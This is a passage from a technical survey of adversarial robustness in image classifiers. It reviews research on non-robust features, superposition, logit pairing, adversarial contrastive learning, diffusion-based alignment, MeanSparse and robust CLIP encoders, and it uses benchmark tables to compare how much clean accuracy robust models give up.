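Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random-target version. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature independent of the label, but the attack then shifts it slightly towards the new label, so a network could learn a robust feature from the adversarial changes. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but point out that it can't explain the next-class version, where the feature is still at least 0.9 for a cat labelled "dog" and so strongly contradicts the label.

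Preetum Nakkiran objected that adversarial examples can also be bugs. He constructed some that don't transfer to other models, and new networks trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. He also built a dataset on which networks became vulnerable only if some labels were wrong or the network overfitted. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to rule out bugs. They claimed that fixing bugs won't be enough, because standard attacks also exploit features that help with ordinary classification.

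Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might be copying the old one by training on its mistaken labels. He showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse in a field "frog", and a second network trained on that label learns the same association. Engstrom and colleagues regard this as support for their view, since copying a feature improves test accuracy only if the feature is useful. Their interpretation seems right, but it means the experiment shows which patterns an existing network uses, and other networks might not learn them.

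Goh also pointed out that the formal definition is too loose. A useful robust feature mixed with a fragile one that carries no information would count as "useful but non-robust". The experimental evidence is stronger than the theory because the next-class experiment excludes this case. An attack would reverse only the fragile part, so the new network would learn nothing that helped on the test set.

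### Reusing robust features for another task

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of another picture by matching values inside an image classifier. It fails with an ordinary ResNet, but in one of the comments, Reiichiro Nakano got it to work with an adversarially trained one, although nobody had trained that network for style transfer.

Robustness may also explain why VGG, an older design, works well for style transfer without adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues measured the robustness of individual layers by dividing the largest change an attack could cause in a layer by the typical difference between two images. VGG's first few layers were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet and worked for style transfer, while VGG's later, less robust layers failed.

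This suggests that robust features can be useful beyond the task they were learned for. But the evidence comes from inspecting images produced by a few networks, and it doesn't show that robust features would give higher accuracy on a new classification task.

### The shape of a class inside a network

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause of fragility in the full set of images that a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as all images to which it gives a "cat" probability above 0.9, whether or not a person would see a cat in them.

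To sample this set, they start with random pixel values and take gradient steps that raise the probability of "cat", bringing any value outside the 0-to-1 range back to the limit. They stop once the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ (lambda) is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Three equal variances give a dimension of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36 ÷ 18 = 2, because most of the variation is in one direction. A second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and tends to be too low when the true dimension is high.

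The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. An ordinary ImageNet network filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, as did CLIP, a model that matches images to text, even when the text was a string of random letters.

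The high dimension of 3,060 is partly another sign that the network is easy to fool. The samples start as random pixel values, which have a participation ratio close to 3,072 regardless of the network. If a network is easy to fool, a few small steps are enough to pass the threshold, and the samples remain almost as varied as the noise they started from.

Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why a high dimension would make a network vulnerable. They represent a class as an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions of image space, and estimate its average squared distance from a random image:

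squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In each direction where the ellipsoid has no extent, the squared distance between a random image and the ellipsoid's centre averages 1/6, which gives the first term. With D at 3,072, this term is about 510 when d is 10 and 2 when d is 3,060. The second term is the distance that remains in the other directions. In their simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50, so a class that fills nearly every dimension is close to any image.

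But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 allows an L2 length of at most 1.74. The ellipsoid model predicts the trend but doesn't explain why such small attacks succeed.

### Evidence from 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, mostly from the RobustBench leaderboard. More robust networks had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and manifolds with fewer dimensions were farther from random images. The paper graphs both trends but gives no correlation coefficients.

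Wong's fast-trained network, with 43.21% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all of its samples looked like noise. Even the most robust networks averaged about 250, far above the 10 of real photographs. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, however, the deer class had a ratio of only 80, and its samples were recognisable as deer. Some of that network's dog and horse samples were also recognisable, with ratios of 133 and 140.

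These results are correlations. Nobody had trained the networks specifically to have lower-dimensional classes, so adversarial training may lower the dimension as a side effect of making networks harder to fool. Only the ellipsoid model shows that changing the dimension changes the distance to a class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their classes have roughly as few dimensions as real photographs do. Testing this would require reducing the dimension without adversarial training and checking whether robustness improves.

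### Fine detail and broad patterns

Low frequencies in an image are its broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies are details that change from one pixel to the next. In another of the Distill comments, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from high frequencies alone.

Robust networks seem to rely on these details less. Huang and colleagues analysed the frequencies in PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks and found that high frequencies mattered less for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one. Similarly, Salvatore and colleagues found that their samples from ordinary networks had about equal power at every frequency, like white noise, while those from more robust networks had relatively more power at low frequencies. Even these didn't fully match real photographs, where power falls roughly with the square of the frequency.

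That property of photographs may help to explain why fine detail is fragile. A pattern at eight times the frequency has about 1/64 of the power, or an eighth of the contrast. The attacker's budget doesn't shrink with the contrast, so the same change is much larger relative to a fine pattern than to a broad one. Fine patterns would then resemble the second measurement in the earlier example, which was useful but easy to reverse.

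This evidence is also correlational, because adversarial training changes many things about a network besides the frequencies it uses. It does not mean that robust networks ignore fine detail, and Rebuffi's group suspected that they need it.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then also slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because most features are absent from any given image.

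An attacker can exploit small overlaps between features by combining their effects. Suppose a "truck" feature overlaps with 50 unrelated features by 0.1 each. Raising one of those features by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to "truck", but raising all 50 adds 0.25. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to attack as superposition increased, though they were reluctant to guess how much this matters in practice.

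Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between features was twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

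In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction of the link between superposition and robustness, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of active features, on ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. Reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training makes representations less varied, and less varied values could be easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

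Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition by limiting the number of dimensions just before the final classification. In an artificial task whose correct answer was known exactly, networks with as many dimensions as classes withstood all 1,000 attacks. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the changes PGD made to inputs closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

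On this account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with, whereas for Ilyas and colleagues a feature's fragility depends on the data and the attack budget. Both accounts predict that attacks will transfer between models, so transfer alone can't show which is right. When Stevinson and colleagues used training data that forced different networks to arrange their features in the same way, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. Gorton and Lewis also think superposition can explain the relabelling experiment, since an attack that works through interference would still activate combinations of useful features that a new network could learn from, but they did not test this.

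Stevinson's group also tested vision transformers on real images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. When they limited the representation to two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89, but the limit cut clean accuracy to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was only 0.16. Without an imposed limit, strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the representation to about six effective dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79.

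Superposition can therefore make a network vulnerable, but overlap between classes in the final layer seems to explain little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions for its classes. Overlap in earlier layers might matter more, but measuring it would require identifying the features in those layers first.

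## Can a model be trained to have robust representations?

Training can make a model's representations more robust, but the methods that have survived strong attacks are variants of adversarial training or additions to it, and they usually gain only a few percentage points. Most of them share one idea. An attack changes a prediction by changing the values in the model's inner layers, so training penalises the distance between the values for an image and the values for its adversarial version:

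loss = (loss on the main task) + λ × D(h(x), h(x′))

Here h(x) and h(x′) are the representations of the clean and attacked images, D measures the distance between these representations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. TRADES applies a similar penalty to the model's final probabilities.

The penalty is useless on its own, because a model could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same representation. Different methods prevent this with class labels, comparisons with other images, or a second network whose representations stay fixed.

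### Adversarial logit pairing

An early version of the idea failed badly. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalised differences between a classifier's logits for a clean image and for its adversarial version. Logits are the scores that a classifier gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. On ImageNet, they reported 27.9% accuracy against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts one particular wrong class.

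Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the released model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). The original test ran PGD for 20 steps, and raising this to 100 greatly reduced accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen class 98.6% of the time. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. The training had made the loss surface around some images bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result, but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released.

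Engstrom and colleagues point out that logit pairing departs from Mądry's min-max objective in two ways. It computes its main loss on clean images, and the released version trained on targeted adversarial examples, which are not the worst allowed changes. The clean-image loss is probably not the main problem, since TRADES has one too and is much more robust. But the attack in TRADES tries to maximise the same difference that the loss penalises, whereas logit pairing penalises the difference at a point chosen for another purpose.

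Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the method and two variants on smaller image datasets. The variants take less computation because they need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing trains the model to give similar logits to pairs of unmodified images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at twice the usual budget (16/255). The weak attack takes 10 steps from one starting point, and the strong attack takes 400 larger steps from each of 100 starting points.

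| Training | Clean accuracy | Weak PGD | Strong PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training, half of each batch | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training, whole batch | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

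Logit squeezing looks like the best defence in the table under the weak attack, but it has almost no real robustness. On MNIST, its accuracy fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, though only when Mosbach and colleagues started PGD from 10,000 random points. Adversarial logit pairing improves accuracy under attack by about three points when added to one kind of adversarial training, but lowers clean accuracy by a similar amount. It gives no improvement when added to the other kind. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the three-point gain was real, because the method also distorts the loss surface.

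### Adversarial contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network on images without labels. The program makes two random versions, or views, of each photograph by cropping it and changing its colours. The network then learns to give the two views similar representations and to give other photographs different ones. The usual loss for one view is

−ln( e^(s⁺/τ) ÷ (e^(s⁺/τ) + the sum of e^(s⁻/τ) over the other photographs) )

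where s⁺ is the similarity between the two views, each s⁻ is the similarity to a different photograph, and τ (tau) is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5, the two views have a similarity of 0.8, and two other photographs both have a similarity of 0. The loss is 0.34. An attacker who lowers the first similarity to 0.2 and raises one of the others to 0.6 increases the loss to 1.36, because the network now "recognises" the wrong photograph.

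Contrastive learning lets adversarial training work without labels. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduced RoCL, which uses PGD to alter one view of a photograph so that the contrastive loss rises as far as the perturbation budget allows. Training then pulls together the representations of the altered view, the original view, and a second view of the same photograph.

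Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, compared three ways of forming the pairs in a similar method, ACL:

- attack both views and pull the two attacked versions together;
- attack one view and pull it towards the other, unattacked view;
- use one pair of clean views and one pair of attacked views, and add the two losses.

Combining clean and attacked pairs worked best. This requires separate batch normalisation settings for clean and attacked images, because the values inside the network have quite different averages and spreads for each type. DAJAT similarly uses separate settings for simple and complex images.

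Both methods still need some labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match two views of the same photograph, but not to assign class names, so Kim and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted one linear layer on top using labelled images. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 91.25% | 0.63% |
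| RoCL, linear layer fitted on clean images | 83.71% | 40.27% |
| RoCL, linear layer fitted on adversarial images | 80.43% | 47.69% |
| Mądry's adversarial training, with labels | 81.63% | 44.50% |
| TRADES, with labels | 77.03% | 48.01% |

RoCL seemed to match supervised training, and it did better against attacks outside the training budget. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, RoCL with the layer fitted on clean data scored 63.82%, compared with 59.26% for Mądry's method.

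The results are very different under AutoAttack, which uses a more varied set of attacks than PGD. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports a robust accuracy of 26.12% for RoCL and 37.62% for ACL, compared with 46.2% for ordinary supervised adversarial training. Kim and colleagues had run PGD for 100 steps, but this lowered RoCL's accuracy by only half a point and did not reveal the weakness that AutoAttack exposed.

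### Why strong augmentation gets in the way

Luo and colleagues traced the gap between ACL and supervised training to augmentation. Contrastive learning needs strong crops and colour changes, because nearly identical views teach the network little about what the photographs have in common. But these changes make the training images unlike the test images. By one statistical measure, the difference was six times as large as with the flips and crops of supervised training. Some crops also contain only black or only white, so views of a bird and a cat can be identical, yet the network has to learn to separate them.

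Halving the augmentation strength raised robust accuracy to 41.79%, still well short of supervised training. Luo's group therefore started at full strength and reduced it in stages to simple flips, while shifting weight from the clean loss to the adversarial one. They then clustered the training images, used the clusters as stand-in labels, and briefly fine-tuned the network on them. The full method, DynACL++, reached 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the supervised network.

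That is impressive for training without labels, but the supervised network was a plain one. Li and Spratling's ResNet-18 reached 48.21% with flips, crops and early stopping, and over 50% with better augmentation. Contrastive training is also slow. Jiang's group pretrained for 1,000 epochs with a five-step attack, and *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023) calls the running time tremendous. Work on the idea continues, for example in *C-LEAD* (2025), which pulls several altered versions of each image towards the original.

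### When labels are scarce

Contrastive training looks more useful as preparation for supervised adversarial training. Jiang's group pretrained a ResNet-18 with ACL, then fine-tuned the whole network with TRADES and all the CIFAR-10 labels. It reached 82.19% clean accuracy and 52.82% accuracy under PGD, compared with 79.90% and 49.36% for a network that started from random weights. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 7.7 and 5.3 points. A larger network on CIFAR-10 gained only 0.8 and 1.3 points.

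The benefit is much greater when few images are labelled. Jiang's group fine-tuned the pretrained network on the labelled images and used it to label the rest. They then went back to the pretrained weights and adversarially trained on all the images. This is close to Carmon's robust self-training, with a pretraining stage added.

| CIFAR-10 labels used | Clean, no pretraining | PGD, no pretraining | Clean, ACL | PGD, ACL |
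|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.79% | 50.43% | 76.66% | 51.09% |
| 1% | 41.88% | 30.46% | 75.66% | 50.67% |

With 1% of the labels, or 500 images, the pretrained network does nearly as well as with 5,000. Most of the difference probably comes from better guesses at the missing labels, since 500 images are too few to train a good classifier from random weights. Given the AutoAttack results above, these PGD scores are best used to compare networks rather than to measure true robustness. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023) cites a later finding that the robustness of adversarial contrastive learning depends on the fine-tuning stage.

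### Pretraining on a larger collection

If robust representations are general, a network should be able to learn them on one image dataset and use them on another. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, 2019) adversarially trained a network on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to CIFAR size, and then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR for only five epochs.

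| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | PGD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on CIFAR alone | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining, then fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robustness rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points, and clean accuracy barely changed. Pretraining without an attack, or with a targeted attack, did not give substantial robustness.

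Two further experiments suggest that the representation itself transfers. When Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned only the last layer, robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, higher than when they trained the whole network on CIFAR alone. When they removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, a smaller network lost only about one point of robust accuracy, so the benefit did not depend on having seen more examples of the CIFAR-10 classes.

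The comparison favours pretraining, because pretraining adds over a million labelled photographs to the training data. The gain is also smaller than it appears under PGD. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-100 network at 28.42% under AutoAttack, about five points below its PGD score. A year later, adversarial weight perturbation reached 28.86% on a slightly larger network without ImageNet.

Transfer is harder without fine-tuning the whole network. Kim and colleagues used a RoCL network, trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, to classify CIFAR-100 and got 45.84% clean accuracy and 15.33% under PGD. Both scores were higher than the 41.59% and 11.63% of an earlier supervised method with a larger network, but robust accuracy was low for both methods.

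### Aligning a classifier with a diffusion model

The strongest recent results come from a network that was never meant to classify anything. Adversarial training already uses diffusion models to generate extra images. Huang and colleagues also use what the diffusion model computes internally, as a target for the classifier's representation. They call this diffusion representation alignment. For each training image:

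1. PGD makes an adversarial version, and the classifier computes its representation.
2. The program adds a little random noise to the clean image, passes it through the diffusion model, and reads the values of a middle layer, averaged over the positions in the image.
3. A projection head, which is a small three-layer network, converts the classifier's representation to the same form as the diffusion model's.
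4. The loss rewards the two for pointing in the same direction.

In symbols,

loss = adversarial training loss − λ × cos(g(h(x′)), d(x + noise))

where h is the classifier's representation, g is the projection head, d is the diffusion model's representation, and λ is 1.2. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96.

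The diffusion model stays frozen, so training changes only the classifier and the projection head. The target comes from the clean image, so the classifier has to keep the attacked image's representation close to that target. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR and 13% longer on ImageNet. The diffusion model and projection head are no longer needed after training, and the remaining ordinary classifier runs at its normal speed. This also makes AutoAttack a fairer test than it is for defences with unusual parts.

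### Why frozen diffusion features are not enough

Fitting a small classifier to the frozen diffusion features without adversarial training would take less compute. Yagoda and colleagues tried this in 2025 and reported 46.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But their classifier adds fresh random noise to every input, which makes the gradient unreliable. Huang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise, as Athalye's group had done with earlier random defences, and robust accuracy fell to 17.3%.

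They then fixed the noise, so that randomness could not interfere with the attack, and fitted a linear layer to the features. The resulting classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it was not competitive with adversarial training. This makes sense, because a diffusion model is trained to remove random noise, not perturbations chosen by an attacker. Adversarially fine-tuning the diffusion model itself gave 87.77% clean and 55.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than alignment achieved with an ordinary classifier and no generated images.

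### Gains in clean and robust accuracy

The table compares adversarial training with and without alignment. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. Networks whose names begin with ViT are vision transformers, and ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network.

| Network | Generated images | Clean, without | Robust, without | Clean, aligned | Robust, aligned |
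|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 55.27% | 89.18% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% | 92.32% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | 93.17% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34% | 35.72% | 69.85% | 36.27% |
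| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53% | 36.52% | 69.95% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% | 49.40% | 74.53% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 54.34% | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 54.88% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Alignment raises both clean and robust accuracy in every row. The gain is largest on CIFAR-10 without generated images. With millions of generated images, alignment adds less than one percentage point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 network has lower robust accuracy than Bartoldson's (73.71%) but higher clean accuracy (95.13% against 93.68%).

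The ImageNet results are more encouraging, because progress on CIFAR-10 has often failed to carry over to ImageNet. Generated images alone raised ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy by about five points, far more than the older generator had in Gowal's experiments, and alignment added two more. These networks started from DINOv3, a strong model pretrained without labels. A vision transformer trained from random weights also improved, with clean accuracy rising from 70.69% to 73.77% and robust accuracy from 48.06% to 50.24%.

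Alignment helped even more against an attack not used in training. For the CIFAR-10 network trained without generated images, accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5 rose from 62.28% to 66.10%.

The result depends heavily on the choice of target. Huang's group trained a classifier with the same architecture as the diffusion model's encoder, on the same noisy images, and used that as the target instead. With a million generated images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without a target. On ImageNet, they tried the features of DINOv3, CLIP and a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even with λ reduced to 0.1. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, worked as a target on CIFAR-10 but improved robustness by only a quarter of a point. The group thinks that learning to remove noise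 gives a diffusion model features that stay meaningful when the input changes, but leaves open which properties make a good target.

### How alignment changes the features

Alignment and generated images seem to improve a classifier in different ways. To see how many dimensions of its representation a network uses, Huang's group kept only the few directions in which the representations vary most. They counted how many directions a CIFAR-10 network needed to recover 99% of its original clean accuracy, and how many gave the highest robust accuracy.

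| Training | Directions for 99% of clean accuracy | Directions for the highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With both | 15 | 23 |

Training on generated images concentrates the network's information about the classes in slightly fewer directions, perhaps because generated photographs are easier to classify than real ones. Alignment spreads this information over more directions and restores some of the variety that adversarial training tends to remove from representations, while keeping the representations of clean and attacked images close together.

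With both methods, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the representations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis would read as less superposition. The increase in the number of useful directions suggests that alignment, at least, does not simply compress the representations. But Huang's group measured these properties after training and did not vary them separately, so the improvement in robustness may have some other cause.

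In the plotted example, restoring more directions first raises and then lowers robust accuracy. Attacks therefore seem to work partly through minor variations that contribute little to clean accuracy.

### MeanSparse and the adaptive attack

MeanSparse tries to remove minor variations from a network that has already finished adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, pass the training images through the network once and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a group of values that one filter computes across the image. They then insert a rule before every activation function:

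- if a value lies within α × σ of the mean, replace it with the mean;
- otherwise, leave it unchanged.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.50, and α is 0.2. Every value between 0.10 and 0.30 becomes 0.20, so an attack that moves a value from 0.22 to 0.28 has no effect. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information, and that removing them hinders the attacker more than the classifier. They choose the value of α that gives the most robustness without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy.

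Amini's group applied MeanSparse to the best models on RobustBench. It raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.57 points to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, by 2.11 points to 44.78% on CIFAR-100, and by 2.56 points to 62.12% on ImageNet. These gains would be remarkable for a step that involves no further training.

However, the rule masks gradients, as rounding pixel values does, because its output is constant within the band around the mean. This is why Amini and colleagues apply the rule after training. The rule can also help an attacker who pushes a value out of the band. In the example, moving a value from 0.29 to 0.31 makes the output jump from 0.20 to 0.31.

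An adaptive attack replaces the rule with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. According to RobustBench, this lowers the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-100 model from 44.78% to 42.25%. The network it was built on has a best known robust accuracy of 42.66%, so the model is slightly less robust than that network.

The CIFAR-10 record comes from the same rule and the same standard attack, so it is equally suspect. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the model that set it as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, because its comparison uses AutoAttack scores.

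### Robust image encoders for vision-language models

CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and learns to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. It can classify photographs without being trained on the specific classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also use CLIP's image encoder to process images. An attack on that encoder can therefore affect every system built on it.

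TeCoA makes the encoder robust by supervised fine-tuning. It attacks labelled images and trains the encoder to keep each one closest to the caption for its correct class. This protects the distinctions between the training classes, but the loss does not preserve other information in the embeddings, such as the details a vision-language model needs to describe a scene.

FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels or captions. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and trains the new one to minimise

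max over x′ within the budget of ‖h_new(x′) − h_original(x)‖²

which is the squared distance between the new embedding of the attacked image and the original embedding of the clean one. If this distance is small for every allowed change, including no change at all, the new encoder gives clean images nearly their old embeddings and attacked images nearly the same ones. Other components that relied on the old embeddings can continue to work, so a developer can replace the encoder inside a vision-language model without retraining the rest.

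Like diffusion alignment, FARE uses a frozen network as its target. Huang's group could not train classifiers towards CLIP's features, but a FARE encoder starts as a copy of its target, which makes matching it much easier.

*Robust CLIP* reports better zero-shot accuracy than earlier methods on both clean and attacked images. The method protects only the image input, so it does not defend against attacks on the text. The study also did not test how well models with the new encoder follow instructions.

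*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) tests its defence on eleven encoders, most of them pretrained by contrastive or related methods. It reports that average accuracy under attack rose from 22.41% to 78.27% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.03% to 73.13% on STL-10, a collection of somewhat larger photographs.

The CIFAR-10 average is higher than any AutoAttack score in this section, but it comes from a semi-black-box setting, in which the attacker lacks full knowledge of the model. Some of the attacks also apply a single change to many images, which is harder than tailoring a change to each one. These scores can't be compared with white-box results. Even after a white-box test, a stronger attack can lower the score substantially, as RoCL's fall from 40.27% to 26.12% shows.

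## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

Nearly every robust model is less accurate on unmodified inputs than an ordinary model of the same design. The loss averages about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, although some recent CIFAR-10 networks lose only 2 to 4. The measured loss depends heavily on which ordinary model is the baseline, and papers on defences seldom include such a baseline.

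### The gap across 186 models

Bunzel collected the missing baselines in VanillaBench, which covers 186 models from four RobustBench rankings. For each model and baseline, the benchmark calculates

gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of the vanilla model

so a negative gap is a loss. One baseline is the best vanilla model on a public leaderboard, Papers with Code. It scores 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. Another is the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust one, or with a similar architecture if nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

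| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best vanilla model | Mean gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

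In the first row, the average robust model misclassifies about one unmodified image in eight. The best vanilla model misclassifies one in 200.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Bartoldson's best CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean accuracy. Its loss can look negligible or substantial, depending on the comparison.

| Baseline | Clean accuracy of the baseline | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla WideResNet-28-10 listed by RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.10 points |
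| WideResNet-28-10, as first published | 96.00% | 2.32 points |
| Median vanilla model on Papers with Code | 98.90% | 5.22 points |
| Best vanilla model on Papers with Code | 99.50% | 5.82 points |

The first two baselines have the same architecture, but their accuracy differs by more than a percentage point because they were trained differently. Neither is a close match for Bartoldson's network, which is much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

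The last two baselines include newer architectures and models pretrained on huge external photo collections. The gap to them therefore reflects better designs and more data as well as the accuracy lost to adversarial training. That comparison is sensible for a company choosing between a robust model and the most accurate available alternative. Measuring the effect of adversarial training alone requires training the same network on the same images with and without it. When Carmon's group did this, robust self-training lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points.

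Using the median vanilla model instead of the best one as the baseline hardly changes the gap on CIFAR-10, but nearly halves it on ImageNet, from 17.88 points to 9.48. Accuracies on the ImageNet leaderboard range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest belong to models trained on only one or a few examples of each class, so the median is a poor guide to what a typical ImageNet model can do.

Bunzel also tried to exclude vanilla models that used outside data. This left the best score unchanged on all three image collections, which suggests that the filter missed some of these models. For example, the best ImageNet score belongs to CoCa, which learns from images with captions, and ImageNet has no captions. The filter relies on the leaderboard's labels, which Bunzel acknowledges may be imperfect.

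### Stand-ins for missing baselines

The matched comparison gives a closer estimate of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, but 94 of its 184 matches substitute a model with a related architecture. Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes one result considerably.

| Images and budget | Exact matches | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 41 of 96 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
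| CIFAR-10, L2 | 9 of 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 10 of 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
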